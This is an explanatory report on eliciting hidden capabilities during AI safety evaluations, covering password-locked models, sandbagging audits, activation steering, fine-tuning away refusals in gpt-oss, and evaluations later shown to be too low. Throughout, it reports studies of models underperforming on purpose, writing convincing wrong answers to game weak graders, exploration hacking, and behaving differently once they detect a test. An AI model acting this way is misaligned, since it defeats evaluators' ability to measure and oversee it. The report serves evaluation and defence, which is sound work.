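A tester can't easily tell how much of an ordinary model's ability remains hidden. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by hiding the ability themselves. In their programming experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to answer well when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker 1-billion-parameter model. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password. The model's score with the password showed how much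 ability there was to recover.

The experiments also covered mathematics, criticism of faulty code, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. MMLU needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a whole program.

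Training on demonstrations from one area of mathematics also unlocked the model's ability in the others, and some of this transfer remained even when each area had its own password. Training on poorer demonstrations, from a weaker Llama model, raised the locked model's score above Llama's but often left it far below its score with the password, however many examples were used. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this result weakens Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

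One of their reinforcement learning methods was expert iteration. The locked model wrote 640 answers, the researchers fine-tuned it on the best 64, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the ability in programming and code criticism. It did much worse in mathematics when the locked model was imitating a model that almost never solved a problem, because there were too few correct answers to learn from.

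These locks may be easier to break than natural ones, because the researchers added most of them to finished models by fine-tuning, which often makes only shallow changes. In a toy experiment, very small models that had learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock, though the total was still small.

In 2025, *The Elicitation Game* compared methods on similar models and on circuit-broken models, which are trained further to divert their internal activity away from the hidden ability. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that prompting and fine-tuning could bring out hidden ability in that comparison, but steering failed. Only fine-tuning worked on code generation, so *The Elicitation Game* recommended it.

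### One demonstration in the auditing games

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a team had to find the sandbagging models in a group of five. Prompts helped little, but the team did better once the rules allowed training. The two sandbaggers, Cedar and Oak, were 70-billion-parameter Llama models that imitated an 8-billion-parameter version. Cedar held back on many kinds of task, while Oak held back only on hacking puzzles that involved tools.

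For each task, the team fine-tuned the model repeatedly on one successful transcript from a stronger model. This always raised Cedar above the score it reached with its password. The team ran out of time to train Oak on hacking puzzles, but a later experiment raised its score on them by about 35 points. Training on other tasks had unlocked Cedar but had not helped Oak at all.

Oak's password added only 13 points, so most of the 35 points can't have been ability that the lock was hiding. Honest models improved too, one of them by 10 points on a set of difficult science questions. In noughts and crosses, the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration. The team also chose the stage of training with the best score on the test itself, which favours lucky results.

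These gains made it hard to tell sandbaggers from honest models. The team classified only two of the five models correctly, up from one before it could train them. This matters less for a capability test, because evaluators need the model's best score whether or not it was sandbagging.

Training the models not to refuse harmful requests did not bring out the hidden ability of either sandbagger, and it lowered scores on most tasks. Earlier studies had more success, often with training data closer to the test. A helpful-only model may therefore still have hidden ability, so evaluators should fine-tune it on the kind of task they intend to measure.

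### Training with weak supervisors

Good demonstrations may not exist for tasks on which a model outperforms the people checking it. Ryd and colleagues studied this problem in 2026 with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models* reports that one team trained the model to give plausible wrong answers in up to 90% of cases when instructed to. Another team tried to recover its ability using only ten verified answers and a weaker model as supervisor, either GPT-4o-mini or the still weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks were Olympiad mathematics, science questions and programming.

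| Training | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Supervised, on GPT-4o-mini's answers | 85–94% |
| Supervised, on Llama's answers | 40% in mathematics |
| Supervised, on the ten verified answers | 83–99% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | Almost none in mathematics |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 88–99% with either supervisor |

Reinforcement learning alone failed. When a weak supervisor graded the answers, the model learned to write convincing wrong ones, which raised its reward but not its accuracy. Grading with the ten verified answers was reliable, but the model almost never produced a correct answer to reward. Supervised training beforehand, even on poor demonstrations, broke the model's pattern of answering wrongly. The model then produced some correct answers, which reinforcement learning could strengthen.

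The combination helped most when the demonstrations were bad. With the Llama supervisor, it raised recovery in mathematics from 40% to 88%. An evaluator who can verify ten answers may need only supervised training, at least on short tasks like these.

The method depends on the model not knowing when it is in training. When the first team gave its model clues that distinguished training from deployment, recovery with the Llama supervisor fell from 88% to 36% in mathematics and from 99% to 60% in science. In some runs, reinforcement learning partly undid the earlier gains, because the model learned to answer correctly in training but kept underperforming in deployment. Evaluators should therefore use the same instructions, prompt formats and tools in training as in deployment.

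### Changing a model's internal activity

An evaluator with white-box access can try to remove the lock without any training. Le and colleagues record a model's activations when it answers honestly and when it sandbags, and take the average difference between them as a direction, v. They then change each activation h to

h − (h · v)v + t v

Here h · v measures how far the activation lies along that direction, and t is its usual value when the model is honest. The edit replaces the sandbagging value with t and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

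In one small model, the value was −28 when the model was locked and +68 when it was unlocked. Accuracy jumped only once the edit had moved the value about 61% of the way, to roughly +31. Setting it to zero recovered only 26% of the lost performance. This may explain why *The Elicitation Game* found that steering failed, since a push that stops short of the threshold has almost no effect.

The edit recovered 94% to 101% of the lost performance on multiple-choice questions in eleven password-locked models. Two to five pairs of examples were enough to find the direction. The edit also worked on two of the models that *The Elicitation Game* released, but recovered only 44% on a third. It failed on circuit-broken models and was unreliable for code generation in a general-purpose model.

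Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, tried switching off attention heads, the model components that carry information between tokens. They ran four models on 400 MMLU questions, grouped the heads whose activity rose and fell together, and looked for those that lost the most connections within their group during sandbagging. Switching these off recovered more ability than switching off random heads in all four models, though the size of the gain varied. It lowered accuracy when the models answered honestly by at most 1.25 points.

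Both methods need examples of the same model being honest and sandbagging. Researchers who built the lock, or told the model to underperform, can easily produce them. An evaluator who only suspects Heron of sandbagging may have no honest examples. Le and colleagues found that a direction derived from school science questions also unlocked hidden hazardous knowledge, so harmless examples might be enough. But a direction derived from one way of inducing sandbagging did not work on another, so an evaluator can't train a model to sandbag and then use its direction on a model that sandbags naturally.

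### Whether present models hold back

When Redwood Research wrote its essay on elicitation, it thought models were barely capable, if at all, of the reasoning that deliberate sandbagging requires, and probably couldn't do it reliably. It noted that nobody had investigated this rigorously.

Models have since come closer to sandbagging on their own. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* cites studies in which models recognised tests, behaved differently in them, and imitated less capable systems. Niyigaba and colleagues cite an experiment in which models deliberately underperformed without being explicitly told to. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6 showed models getting better at recognising tests and adjusting their behaviour.

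A model that recognises a test does not necessarily underperform in it. The experiments on deliberate underperformance used situations that researchers had constructed, so they show that models can sandbag but give little evidence of how often they do so in ordinary evaluations. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* says current models are unlikely to be able to escape basic monitoring. It also warns that hidden underperformance could arise by accident, for instance if a developer tries to remove dangerous knowledge but only suppresses it.

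Normal-looking scores are weak evidence that a model isn't sandbagging. A developer might argue that its model does better on easy tasks than on hard ones and that its scores don't depart suddenly from earlier trends, and Redwood Research accepts this as evidence. But Cedar was sandbagging, and its mistakes resembled those of a real, weaker model. Before the auditors could train it, they declared it the only one of the five models fit to deploy.

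### When a fine-tuned score supports an upper limit

If a developer can't rule out sandbagging, it can try to train it away and treat the resulting score as an upper limit. Redwood Research breaks the argument for this into three claims:

1. If the model would underperform on the test tasks, it also underperforms on the training tasks.
2. The training signal penalises underperformance, so the model earns a lower reward, or matches the demonstrations less well, when it holds back.
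3. When the signal penalises underperformance, training removes it.

The training tasks may be too few to show the underperformance. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks and uses five for training and five for testing. If a model sandbags on only one task, and that task is in the test set, the model will not show the behaviour in training. Oak behaved similarly when the auditors trained it on other tasks.

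A model may also detect that it did not write the demonstrations. It could then imitate them during training but underperform whenever it writes its own answers. One possible remedy is to insert human-written passages into the model's own text at irregular points, so that the model can't predict which kind of text comes next.

The training signal can't penalise underperformance that the grader doesn't recognise. Human graders who are less capable than the model can partly make up for this by taking more time, for instance by spending a week checking what an agent did in five minutes. This may not be enough if the model is far more capable than they are.

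Demonstrations have a similar limit, because a model's best strategy may be one that people wouldn't think of or couldn't carry out. On the machine-learning tasks in RE-Bench, AI agents check their score about eight times as often as people do. An agent that learned to copy people might do worse than one that used its own approach.

Even with a good signal, a model may avoid the approaches that would earn a high reward, so reinforcement learning never finds them. This is called exploration hacking. Redwood Research suggests that evaluators propose an approach and check whether the model follows it, but this works only if they can think of a good one. Training may also fail to correct rare lapses. If Heron holds back on one training task in 1,000, correcting this barely improves its average result, even though that task may be the dangerous one.

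Redwood Research doesn't require training to remove all underperformance, because a safety margin can cover a small shortfall. Experiments on password-locked models can help set the margin, but researchers already know which abilities are locked, so the experiments can't show whether training would recover an ability that nobody has yet observed.

### Eliciting an ability or teaching it

A higher score after fine-tuning may come from ability that Heron already had or from ability it gained during fine-tuning. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that the score before fine-tuning doesn't show which, because a model with a latent skill may score the same as one without it, and both can improve with more data. The difference matters because people with little data or computing power may be able to bring out a latent ability.

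To judge whether training taught a skill or brought it out, evaluators can look at how much data the gain required, whether it extends to new tasks, and how much a comparison model gains from the same training. Suppose 20 demonstrations raise Heron's repair rate from 22% to 60% on new programs, including some with kinds of fault the demonstrations didn't cover. The same training raises an older model from 22% to only 26%. The demonstrations evidently don't teach much by themselves, so Heron probably had most of the skill already, though it may instead learn faster. If the gain had disappeared on other kinds of fault, Heron would probably have learned particular repairs, like the models that copied winning moves at noughts and crosses.

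Another check is to give the untrained model many attempts at the tasks it solves only after training. Researchers have used this method in a dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning ability or just makes existing successes more frequent. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original models when both had one attempt at each problem, but the original models did better when both had tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version within 128 attempts.

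Yue and colleagues read the working for 25 very hard problems that an original model had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them, so the model's success doesn't seem to come from lucky guesses. They concluded that reinforcement learning narrowed the range of problems the models could solve, whereas training on a stronger model's answers could widen it.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 mathematics problems that a small model got wrong when it always chose the most probable token, but solved after reinforcement learning. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Longer training improved the model's reasoning, but this gain was modest and much smaller than the gain from learning to format answers properly.

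Some tasks give a different result. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a family of problems that a small Qwen model never fully solved in 128 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning in stages, it solved all of them. A model with a 2% success rate on a problem would fail 128 times in a row about 8% of the time, so the failures don't prove the ability was absent. But failure across the whole family suggests the original rate was very low, and calling the ability latent would be misleading if hardly anyone could have reached it by sampling.

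These findings are compatible if short training on familiar problems mostly makes a model succeed more often at problems it can already solve, while longer training on unfamiliar ones can teach it new skills. Given the results of Yue and colleagues, safety evaluators should not assume that the trained model is always more capable. If an attacker can check answers easily, evaluators should also give the original model many attempts.

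### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, for dangerous tasks to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes a technically skilled attacker who has specialist data and millions of dollars' worth of computing power but lacks the means to build such a model from scratch. OpenAI mainly used reinforcement learning, with the same software it uses to train its own reasoning models.

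They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained one version for biology, with web browsing, and another for hacking, to see whether either would reach the level that OpenAI's safety policy calls High. In biology, this means being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

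The biology version improved substantially on many tests, partly because it no longer refused. It still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High.

The hacking version gained little. It trained on 264 puzzles, but its improvement on harder puzzles was within the margin of error, and without hints it completed none of the simulated attacks on networks. The original model had never refused these tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time or giving up too soon, which OpenAI had already tried to correct in earlier training. Supervised fine-tuning and a method that chose the best of several next steps each added no more than four points.

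According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. The fine-tuning was a serious attempt to match what a well-funded attacker could do. Testing the fine-tuned model was much more informative than testing the released model, which refused almost every question on one of the biology tests.

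A stronger attacker might still get more out of the model than Wallace and colleagues did. They acknowledge that their training data were limited and their scaffolds simple. They also did not restore the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, which might have added knowledge that reinforcement learning can't supply. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking puzzle to solve 75% of them. Needing that many attempts would deter someone trying to attack a live system without being detected, but perhaps not someone searching published code for flaws on their own computer.

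OpenAI also considered how much releasing gpt-oss would add to what was already available. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other models, so they probably underestimated their abilities and overstated how much gpt-oss added. But they warn against judging each release only by comparison with the last, because a series of small increases in ability could still make open models dangerous.

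## Deciding when elicitation is sufficient

Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tried every way to improve gpt-oss. Nobody can try everything, so the decision to stop depends on how much the untried methods would probably add. Evaluators can begin to estimate this from the record of their own progress.

### Measuring returns to effort

Evaluators can plot their best development-set score so far against the effort they have spent, measured in hours, money or methods tried. Suppose a team spends 160 hours improving Heron's prompts, with these invented results:

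| Hours of work | Best development score so far | Test score of the same version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | 33% |
| 20 | 45% | 43% |
| 40 | 51% | 48% |
| 80 | 54% | 49% |
| 160 | 55% | 49% |

The best score so far can never fall, and luck or overfitting may explain some of its rises. The test scores are therefore a better guide. They rose by 16 points, 15 of them in the first 40 hours. The team should save the best version from each stage and run all of these versions on the test tasks only at the end, to avoid tuning Heron to those tasks.

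The curve has flattened, but this could mean that Heron is near its limit, that prompting has no more to give, or that the team has run out of ideas. To find out which, someone has to try something different. These are invented test scores after two further efforts:

| Why the curve flattened | The same team tries fine-tuning | A new team takes over for a week |
|---|---|---|
| Heron is near its limit | 50% | 51% |
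| Prompting has no more to give | 66% | 67% |
| The team has run out of ideas | 50% | 64% |

Even the first row shows only that two teams found nothing better with the methods they knew.

*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) gives an example of an exhausted method. It tracked the tokens used by AI agents assigned to train other models. On easier tests, extra tokens raised the score, mostly early on. On harder tests, the agents used the extra tokens to refine a strategy they had already chosen, even when the task required a different one.

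Models also level off at different points. In one set of tasks in *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026), three models had made 91% to 100% of their later gains by the time they had used 60% of their budget, while GLM 5.2 had made only 71.5%. A stopping point that suits one model may be too early for another. These two studies measured the agents' effort, so evaluators should check whether scores are still rising at the token cap, as well as whether their own elicitation work is still raising them.

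### METR's stopping rule

The guidelines from ARC Evals (now METR) base the decision on what causes the remaining failures. Evaluators look for the most important causes on the development set, try to remove them, and repeat. They can stop once they have dealt with every spurious failure, such as a bug or a refusal, and one of these conditions also holds:

- They have addressed every major type of failure.
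- They have addressed the five most important causes, but new types of failure keep appearing.

For a real failure, a good-faith attempt to fix it is enough, even if the attempt doesn't work. The second condition keeps the work from going on forever, since removing one failure often exposes another. But it also lets evaluators stop while the score is still rising, so they should check whether the score has leveled off and, if it hasn't, allow a larger margin for later gains.

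METR (2024) wanted a small team to be able to complete its protocol in about a month, for a few million dollars. If a developer's team can't elicit much more from a model in a month, METR considers this moderately good evidence that nobody else will make huge gains without a large effort. However, the team may have missed a simple trick through bad luck, and progress elsewhere may later make large gains easy. The team may also miss a technique that improves reasoning on every task, because a list of specific failures may never point to it.

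At the end, ARC Evals asks the evaluators to declare two things:

1. They know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and don't think another team could significantly raise its test score.
2. They believe that any safety margin they have calculated is large enough to cover gains from further elicitation, scale or time.

In the first statement, evaluators claim only that they know of no approach that would predictably produce a large gain within a week. They can make this claim even though another team might get such a gain from one of 100 strategies it tried.

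ARC Evals suggests checking the declaration later by asking another team to beat the score and by comparing the model's future performance with the projection. These checks matter because a team with few ideas could sign the declaration honestly and still be wrong. Evaluators can also test their procedure in advance on a password-locked model. If the procedure works, the model's final score should be the same with and without the lock.

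Developers may know of improvements that outside evaluators don't. For its evaluation of GPT-5, METR asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its capability measurements were not misleading.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Even a thorough team can only use the methods available at the time. To estimate what later methods might add, researchers need to compare past improvements, but ten points on a mathematics test and ten on a general knowledge test may represent very different amounts of progress. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) studied post-training enhancements, which improve a finished model without another large training run, and converted their gains into a common unit.

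Suppose developers train a model with an amount of computing power C, and an enhancement then raises its score. Let C′ be the computing power they would have needed to train a model that reached the same score without the enhancement. Then:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

For example, writing out its steps raised the GSM8K score of Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM more than scaling the model up to 540 billion parameters did. Both versions trained on the same amount of text, so writing out the steps was worth at least an 8.7-fold increase in training compute (540 ÷ 62).

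Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues examined had a gain above 5, and some exceeded 20. Fine-tuning a model to use them typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

These estimates are rough. Google gave the largest PaLM too little training data for its size, so the ninefold figure is probably too high, and Davidson and colleagues found much smaller gains in newer models. The measure is also misleading when extra training barely improves the score, because matching even a modest enhancement then takes an enormous increase in training. One extrapolation gave a 1.2-million-fold gain on a mathematics test. For a task that no model can do without tools, the measure has no useful meaning. Researchers may also choose tests that make their own methods look good.

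The gain from an enhancement can also change with the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore treats the gain from better training methods as a function of computing power and warns that a single multiplier can mislead. Evaluators also cannot simply multiply the gains from several enhancements. Two enhancements that each give a fivefold gain may together give much less than a 25-fold gain, because they may fix some of the same failures.

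### METR's 2024 study of GPT-4

METR (2024) measured the effect of enhancements on 195 tasks from 12 families, including programming, repairing servers and answering difficult questions. Each run could use up to 500,000 tokens, and success rates had levelled off by that point.

| Version of GPT-4 | Success rate, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| Before OpenAI's post-training, in a simple scaffold | 5% ± 2 |
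| OpenAI's June 2023 release, in the same scaffold | 30% ± 6 |
| The same release, in METR's best scaffold | 38% ± 6 |

OpenAI's training added 26 points before rounding, about as much as METR's best agent gained from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4. METR's own work added eight points, which was not statistically significant. That work included tools for browsing and editing files, and a second model, which METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings, that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step.

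The contrast may be exaggerated. METR spent only a day or two finding a prompt for the untrained version, so that version's true starting point may have been higher than 5%. METR also chose tasks it expected to be suitably difficult for these agents, which may have inflated the differences between them.

The eight-point gain METR achieved may understate how much others could have improved the model, because METR had no access to the weights and could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's service. Elicitation might also improve performance more on dangerous tasks if OpenAI's training had neglected the skills they require. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve a model dramatically once its developer has trained it competently to act as an agent, but still expected substantial room for improvement.

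### Gains measured since then

Later in 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that this kind of training improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in computing power, with a plausible range of 1 to 100 times. In Anthropic's Claude models, the training itself and the longer thinking it made possible contributed about equally. About 10% of the benchmarks with suitable data showed essentially no gain. The tenfold estimate is rough because Epoch AI had few data points and was not certain which models shared a base model.

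Scaffolds can still add a great deal to a finished model. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), scaffolds built by other AI models raised GPT-5.4-mini's average score from 0.49 to 0.76, and the best one raised it to 0.91. A scaffold based on human ideas scored even higher. However, the 0.49 came from the model with no scaffold, so a competent first evaluation would already have captured part of this gain.

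A smaller change can help even an agent that already has tools. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) describes a general change to the prompt of an agent built on OpenAI's Codex. The change raised average scores in all four ARC-AGI-3 configurations and in seven of eight comparisons on a maze test, although the agent also used more tokens. The effects on Terminal-Bench were small and mixed.

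Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared the performance of 18 models in different scaffolds. Changing the scaffold sometimes made a model about 100 times cheaper to run at the same accuracy, but the same change could help one model and hurt another.

Later gains may be getting smaller. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) found that adding structure to a strong coding agent often made it worse, and suggests that developers now train models to do what the scaffold used to do. Despite its title, *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* includes a guess that the elicitation gap has shrunk or stayed the same since GPT-4 because reinforcement learning brings out more of a model's ability.

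Training may not be able to replace every scaffold, though. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) reports that models trained to work without a scaffold fell short of what models of the same size could do with one, although larger models and longer reasoning narrowed or closed the gap. The paper also proves, under an assumption from complexity theory, that some search scaffolds can compute things that a model cannot compute with only a short chain of reasoning.

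None of these studies follows a single model for months after release, so they don't show how fast its score rises. Eli and Joel tried to forecast such gains for SaferAI, which assesses the risks of advanced AI. They concluded that they had insufficient data and that researchers needed experiments on how enhancements combine. Gundlach and colleagues also had too little data to say how scaffolds had improved over time or how much more they could improve.

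### From an estimate to a margin or a test date

METR's protocol adds an allowance for future gains to the measured score before comparing it with a danger threshold. Davidson and colleagues instead describe setting the threshold below the level the developer considers dangerous. In 2023, for instance, Anthropic counted a task as passed even if the model succeeded only 10% of the time, and treated its threshold as met if the model passed half the tasks.

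Either way, the developer can calculate when to test again. Let T be the danger threshold, s the measured score, e an allowance for error, g the expected gain per month, and r the number of months needed to respond to a bad result. The longest safe wait is then:

months until the next test = (T − s − e) ÷ g − r

Suppose the threshold is 65%, Heron scores 49%, and the developer allows six points for error and one month to respond. That leaves a margin of 10 points. If new methods add two points a month, the developer can wait four months (10 ÷ 2 − 1). If they add five points a month, it can wait only one month. If the result is zero or less, the developer needs to take precautions immediately.

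A later test doesn't help once the developer has published the weights. At two points a month, Heron would gain 48 points in two years, but the margin allows for only ten.

Evaluators can also convert a compute-equivalent gain into a margin if they know how scores rise with training compute. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points, an enhancement worth a fivefold increase adds 15 × log₁₀ 5, or about 10.5 points, which would use up Heron's margin by itself.

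All these calculations assume that future enhancements resemble past ones. If a new kind of training added 20 points in the second month, Heron would score 69%, well above the threshold, two months before its next test. METR's eight-point gain came from prompts, tools and better choices between actions, so no one could have used it to predict the gain from reasoning training a few months later.

The danger from such a jump depends on who can use the new method. Reasoning training changes the weights, so customers with access only to a hosted model can't apply it, and the developer can test the retrained model before release. But a new scaffold may work with the hosted model on the day someone publishes it, so the developer should repeat the test whenever a new kind of method appears, as well as on the planned dates.

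*We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* also suggests a way to bound the gap on messy tasks, where success is hard to check. Evaluators can measure how well the model does on the kinds of task its developer used for reinforcement learning, then assume that better elicitation could bring it to the same level on messy tasks. This may be far too cautious, but it doesn't require an estimate of monthly progress. A new method that improved performance on both kinds of task would still make the bound out of date.

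### Competitions and bounties

Evaluators who claim that nobody else could easily get better performance from a model can test that claim by offering a prize to anyone who does. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* describes Palisade Research's attempt to use competitions this way. In March 2025, Palisade invited teams to enter AI agents in a 48-hour hacking contest with 20 puzzles and $7,500 in prizes. It set the difficulty so that its own agent, React&Plan, would solve about half of the puzzles.

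React&Plan, which Palisade had used to set the difficulty, solved 14 puzzles, and four of the seven agents solved 19. One of those four was Palisade's other entry, Claude Code with a prompt for hacking puzzles. Palisade therefore already had a much better agent than React&Plan, and no outside team beat it. Of the other agents that solved 19, one took its designers about 500 hours of work and another took 17. The extra hours may still have been useful, but the puzzles were too easy to show a difference.

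The result was clearer in a harder contest later that month, where an outside team's agent solved 20 of 62 puzzles and Palisade's best agent solved five. About two-thirds of the puzzles required contact with other machines, which Palisade had not designed its scaffold to handle. If Palisade had relied only on its own agents, it would have reported a success rate of 8% instead of 32%.

These contests compared whole agents. To test whether evaluators have elicited enough from one model, the organisers should give every team that model and the same budget. Heron's evaluators could allow $50 per run and offer a prize for beating their 49% score by at least five percentage points on new, hidden tasks. If 40 skilled teams tried and failed, the evaluators could be much more confident in their declaration.

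An unclaimed prize is weak evidence that elicitation was sufficient if few skilled teams entered. Palisade invited nine companies that build AI for hacking, and none accepted, though another such company asked to take part. Palisade suspects these companies have other ways to prove their worth. They may also prefer to keep their best methods private.

Open contests are also unsuitable for the most dangerous tasks. A public contest to get a helpful-only model to design a weapon could produce the method the evaluators fear. The evaluators could invite a few vetted teams instead, but then fewer people would be looking for what they had missed.

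## Evaluations later shown to be too low

In several published cases, a second team got much better results from a model than the first team had. The headline comparisons often exaggerate the effect of better elicitation, because the second team also used a newer model, dropped some tasks or allowed more attempts. The effect of elicitation is the difference that remains when those factors are held equal.

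### Project Naptime and CyberSecEval 2

Meta's *CyberSecEval 2* (2024) tests whether models can exploit security flaws in small programs. In the buffer overflow tests, the model must change the program's output by supplying an input too long for the memory set aside for it, which overwrites other data. In the memory corruption tests, the model must supply an input that crashes the program. Meta concluded that no model did very well and that present models were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence.

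Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought that the set-up made the tests unrealistically hard. The model received the whole program and had to reply with the input alone, without any reasoning. Their own scaffold, Naptime, let the model reason, browse the code, run Python and use a debugger, and it checked each proposed input automatically. They also reran Meta's prompt, which makes a fair comparison possible. GPT-4 Turbo scored as follows, where 1.00 is a full pass on every task:

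| Test | Attempts per task | Meta's prompt | Naptime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 1 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| Buffer overflow | 20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Memory corruption (corrected tasks) | 1 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Memory corruption (corrected tasks) | 20 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

The headline twentyfold improvement comes from comparing Meta's reported score of 0.05 with the 1.00 that Naptime reached with 20 attempts. But the gain on buffer overflow tests is still very large when both get one attempt.

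The other headline result, a rise from 0.24 to 0.76 on memory corruption, is less convincing. Meta's score for GPT-4 Turbo was 0.16, and a more reliable crash detector doubled it without giving the model any help. Some tasks also had an easy solution that Meta hadn't intended. After that solution was removed, Naptime raised the score by only 0.06 with one attempt and 0.23 with 20 attempts.

GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on buffer overflows barely rose, from 0.19 to 0.21 with 20 attempts. That result may itself be too low, because neither prompt told the model that it had to exploit a flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence saying so, the score of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash rose from 0.26 to 0.72. They expected GPT-3.5 Turbo to improve too, but didn't report a test of it.

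Meta's conclusion about real attacks may still have been right. Glazunov and Brand described the research that models could do as "rather basic" and thought models needed to improve substantially before they could affect security researchers' daily work. Meta had chosen tasks that it thought a model could solve reliably only after a significant breakthrough. It seems to have underestimated how well models could score on those tasks and overestimated what a high score would mean.

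### Plain agents on InterCode-CTF

InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 high-school-level hacking puzzles in which the model has to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. Its designers reported that GPT-4 solved 40%. Google DeepMind reported 29% for Gemini 1.0, which suggested little ability to exploit security flaws. A specialised scaffold called EnIGMA reached 72%. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) at Palisade Research reached 95% after some weeks of work with well-known techniques.

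Palisade's agent used GPT-4o, with OpenAI's o1-preview to write the plans, and had five attempts at each puzzle. Palisade left out 15 puzzles, mostly because they relied on websites that were no longer available. It didn't rerun Gemini 1.0, so the rise from 29% to 95% doesn't show how much of that model's ability DeepMind had missed. EnIGMA's 72 solutions would be a score of 85% if they all came from the 85 puzzles that Palisade kept.

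The most useful comparison comes from Palisade's tests with GPT-4o alone:

| Scaffold | Attempts per puzzle | Puzzles solved (of 85) |
|---|---|---|
| InterCode's original design | 1 | 26 |
| InterCode's original design | 10 | 43 |
| Palisade's design | 5 | 79 |

With the new scaffold, the model solved 36 more puzzles with half as many attempts. The scaffold gave it its full history, common hacking tools and 30 turns instead of ten. When Turtayev and colleagues undid such changes one at a time, the finished agent lost at most eight puzzles, so no single change explains the gain.

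Some of the 36-puzzle gain may not reflect better hacking. Palisade developed the agent on the same puzzles it used for the final score, and the models may have seen some answers in training. When the researchers asked an agent to submit flags without solving anything, it got nine right. Subtracting nine from the new total alone would still leave a gain of 27. But that test can't show whether a model remembers how to solve a puzzle without remembering its flag, and Turtayev and colleagues say it didn't settle their doubts.

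### GPT-4o on ARC-AGI

Each puzzle in the first ARC-AGI test, a predecessor of the games in ARC-AGI-3, shows a few pairs of grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that attempts to beat the test with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that GPT-4o, with ARC Prize's standard prompt, solved 9% of the public puzzles and 5% of the semi-private ones.

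Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write 2,048 programs for each puzzle, then used software to check which ones reproduced the example pairs. This raised the score to 42% or 43%, depending on the source, at least 33 points above either baseline with the same model. The selection is fair because every solver can see the examples. However, Greenblatt's method used far more computation than the standard prompt, and accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of programs.

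ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* still cites GPT-4o's 5% score as evidence that such models apply memorised patterns and can't adapt to novelty. ARC Prize reasonably objects to counting Greenblatt's higher score against this view, since brute-force search without any AI can solve at least half of the puzzles. But Greenblatt's score is the better measure of what people can do with GPT-4o.

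### Cases from 2025 and 2026

CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. In late 2025 its designers published a result for Claude Opus 4.5 in their own scaffold, CORE-Agent. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then told them that the same model did far better in Claude Code. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* explains that they spent three days checking his result and then declared the benchmark solved, less than two weeks after publishing their own result.

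The model and the benchmark stayed the same, so the gain came from changing the scaffold and from the team correcting grading errors by hand. The leaderboard's *Claude Code* page lists 77.8% for Opus 4.5 but only 42.2% for Opus 4.1, so the scaffold didn't make every model good at the task.

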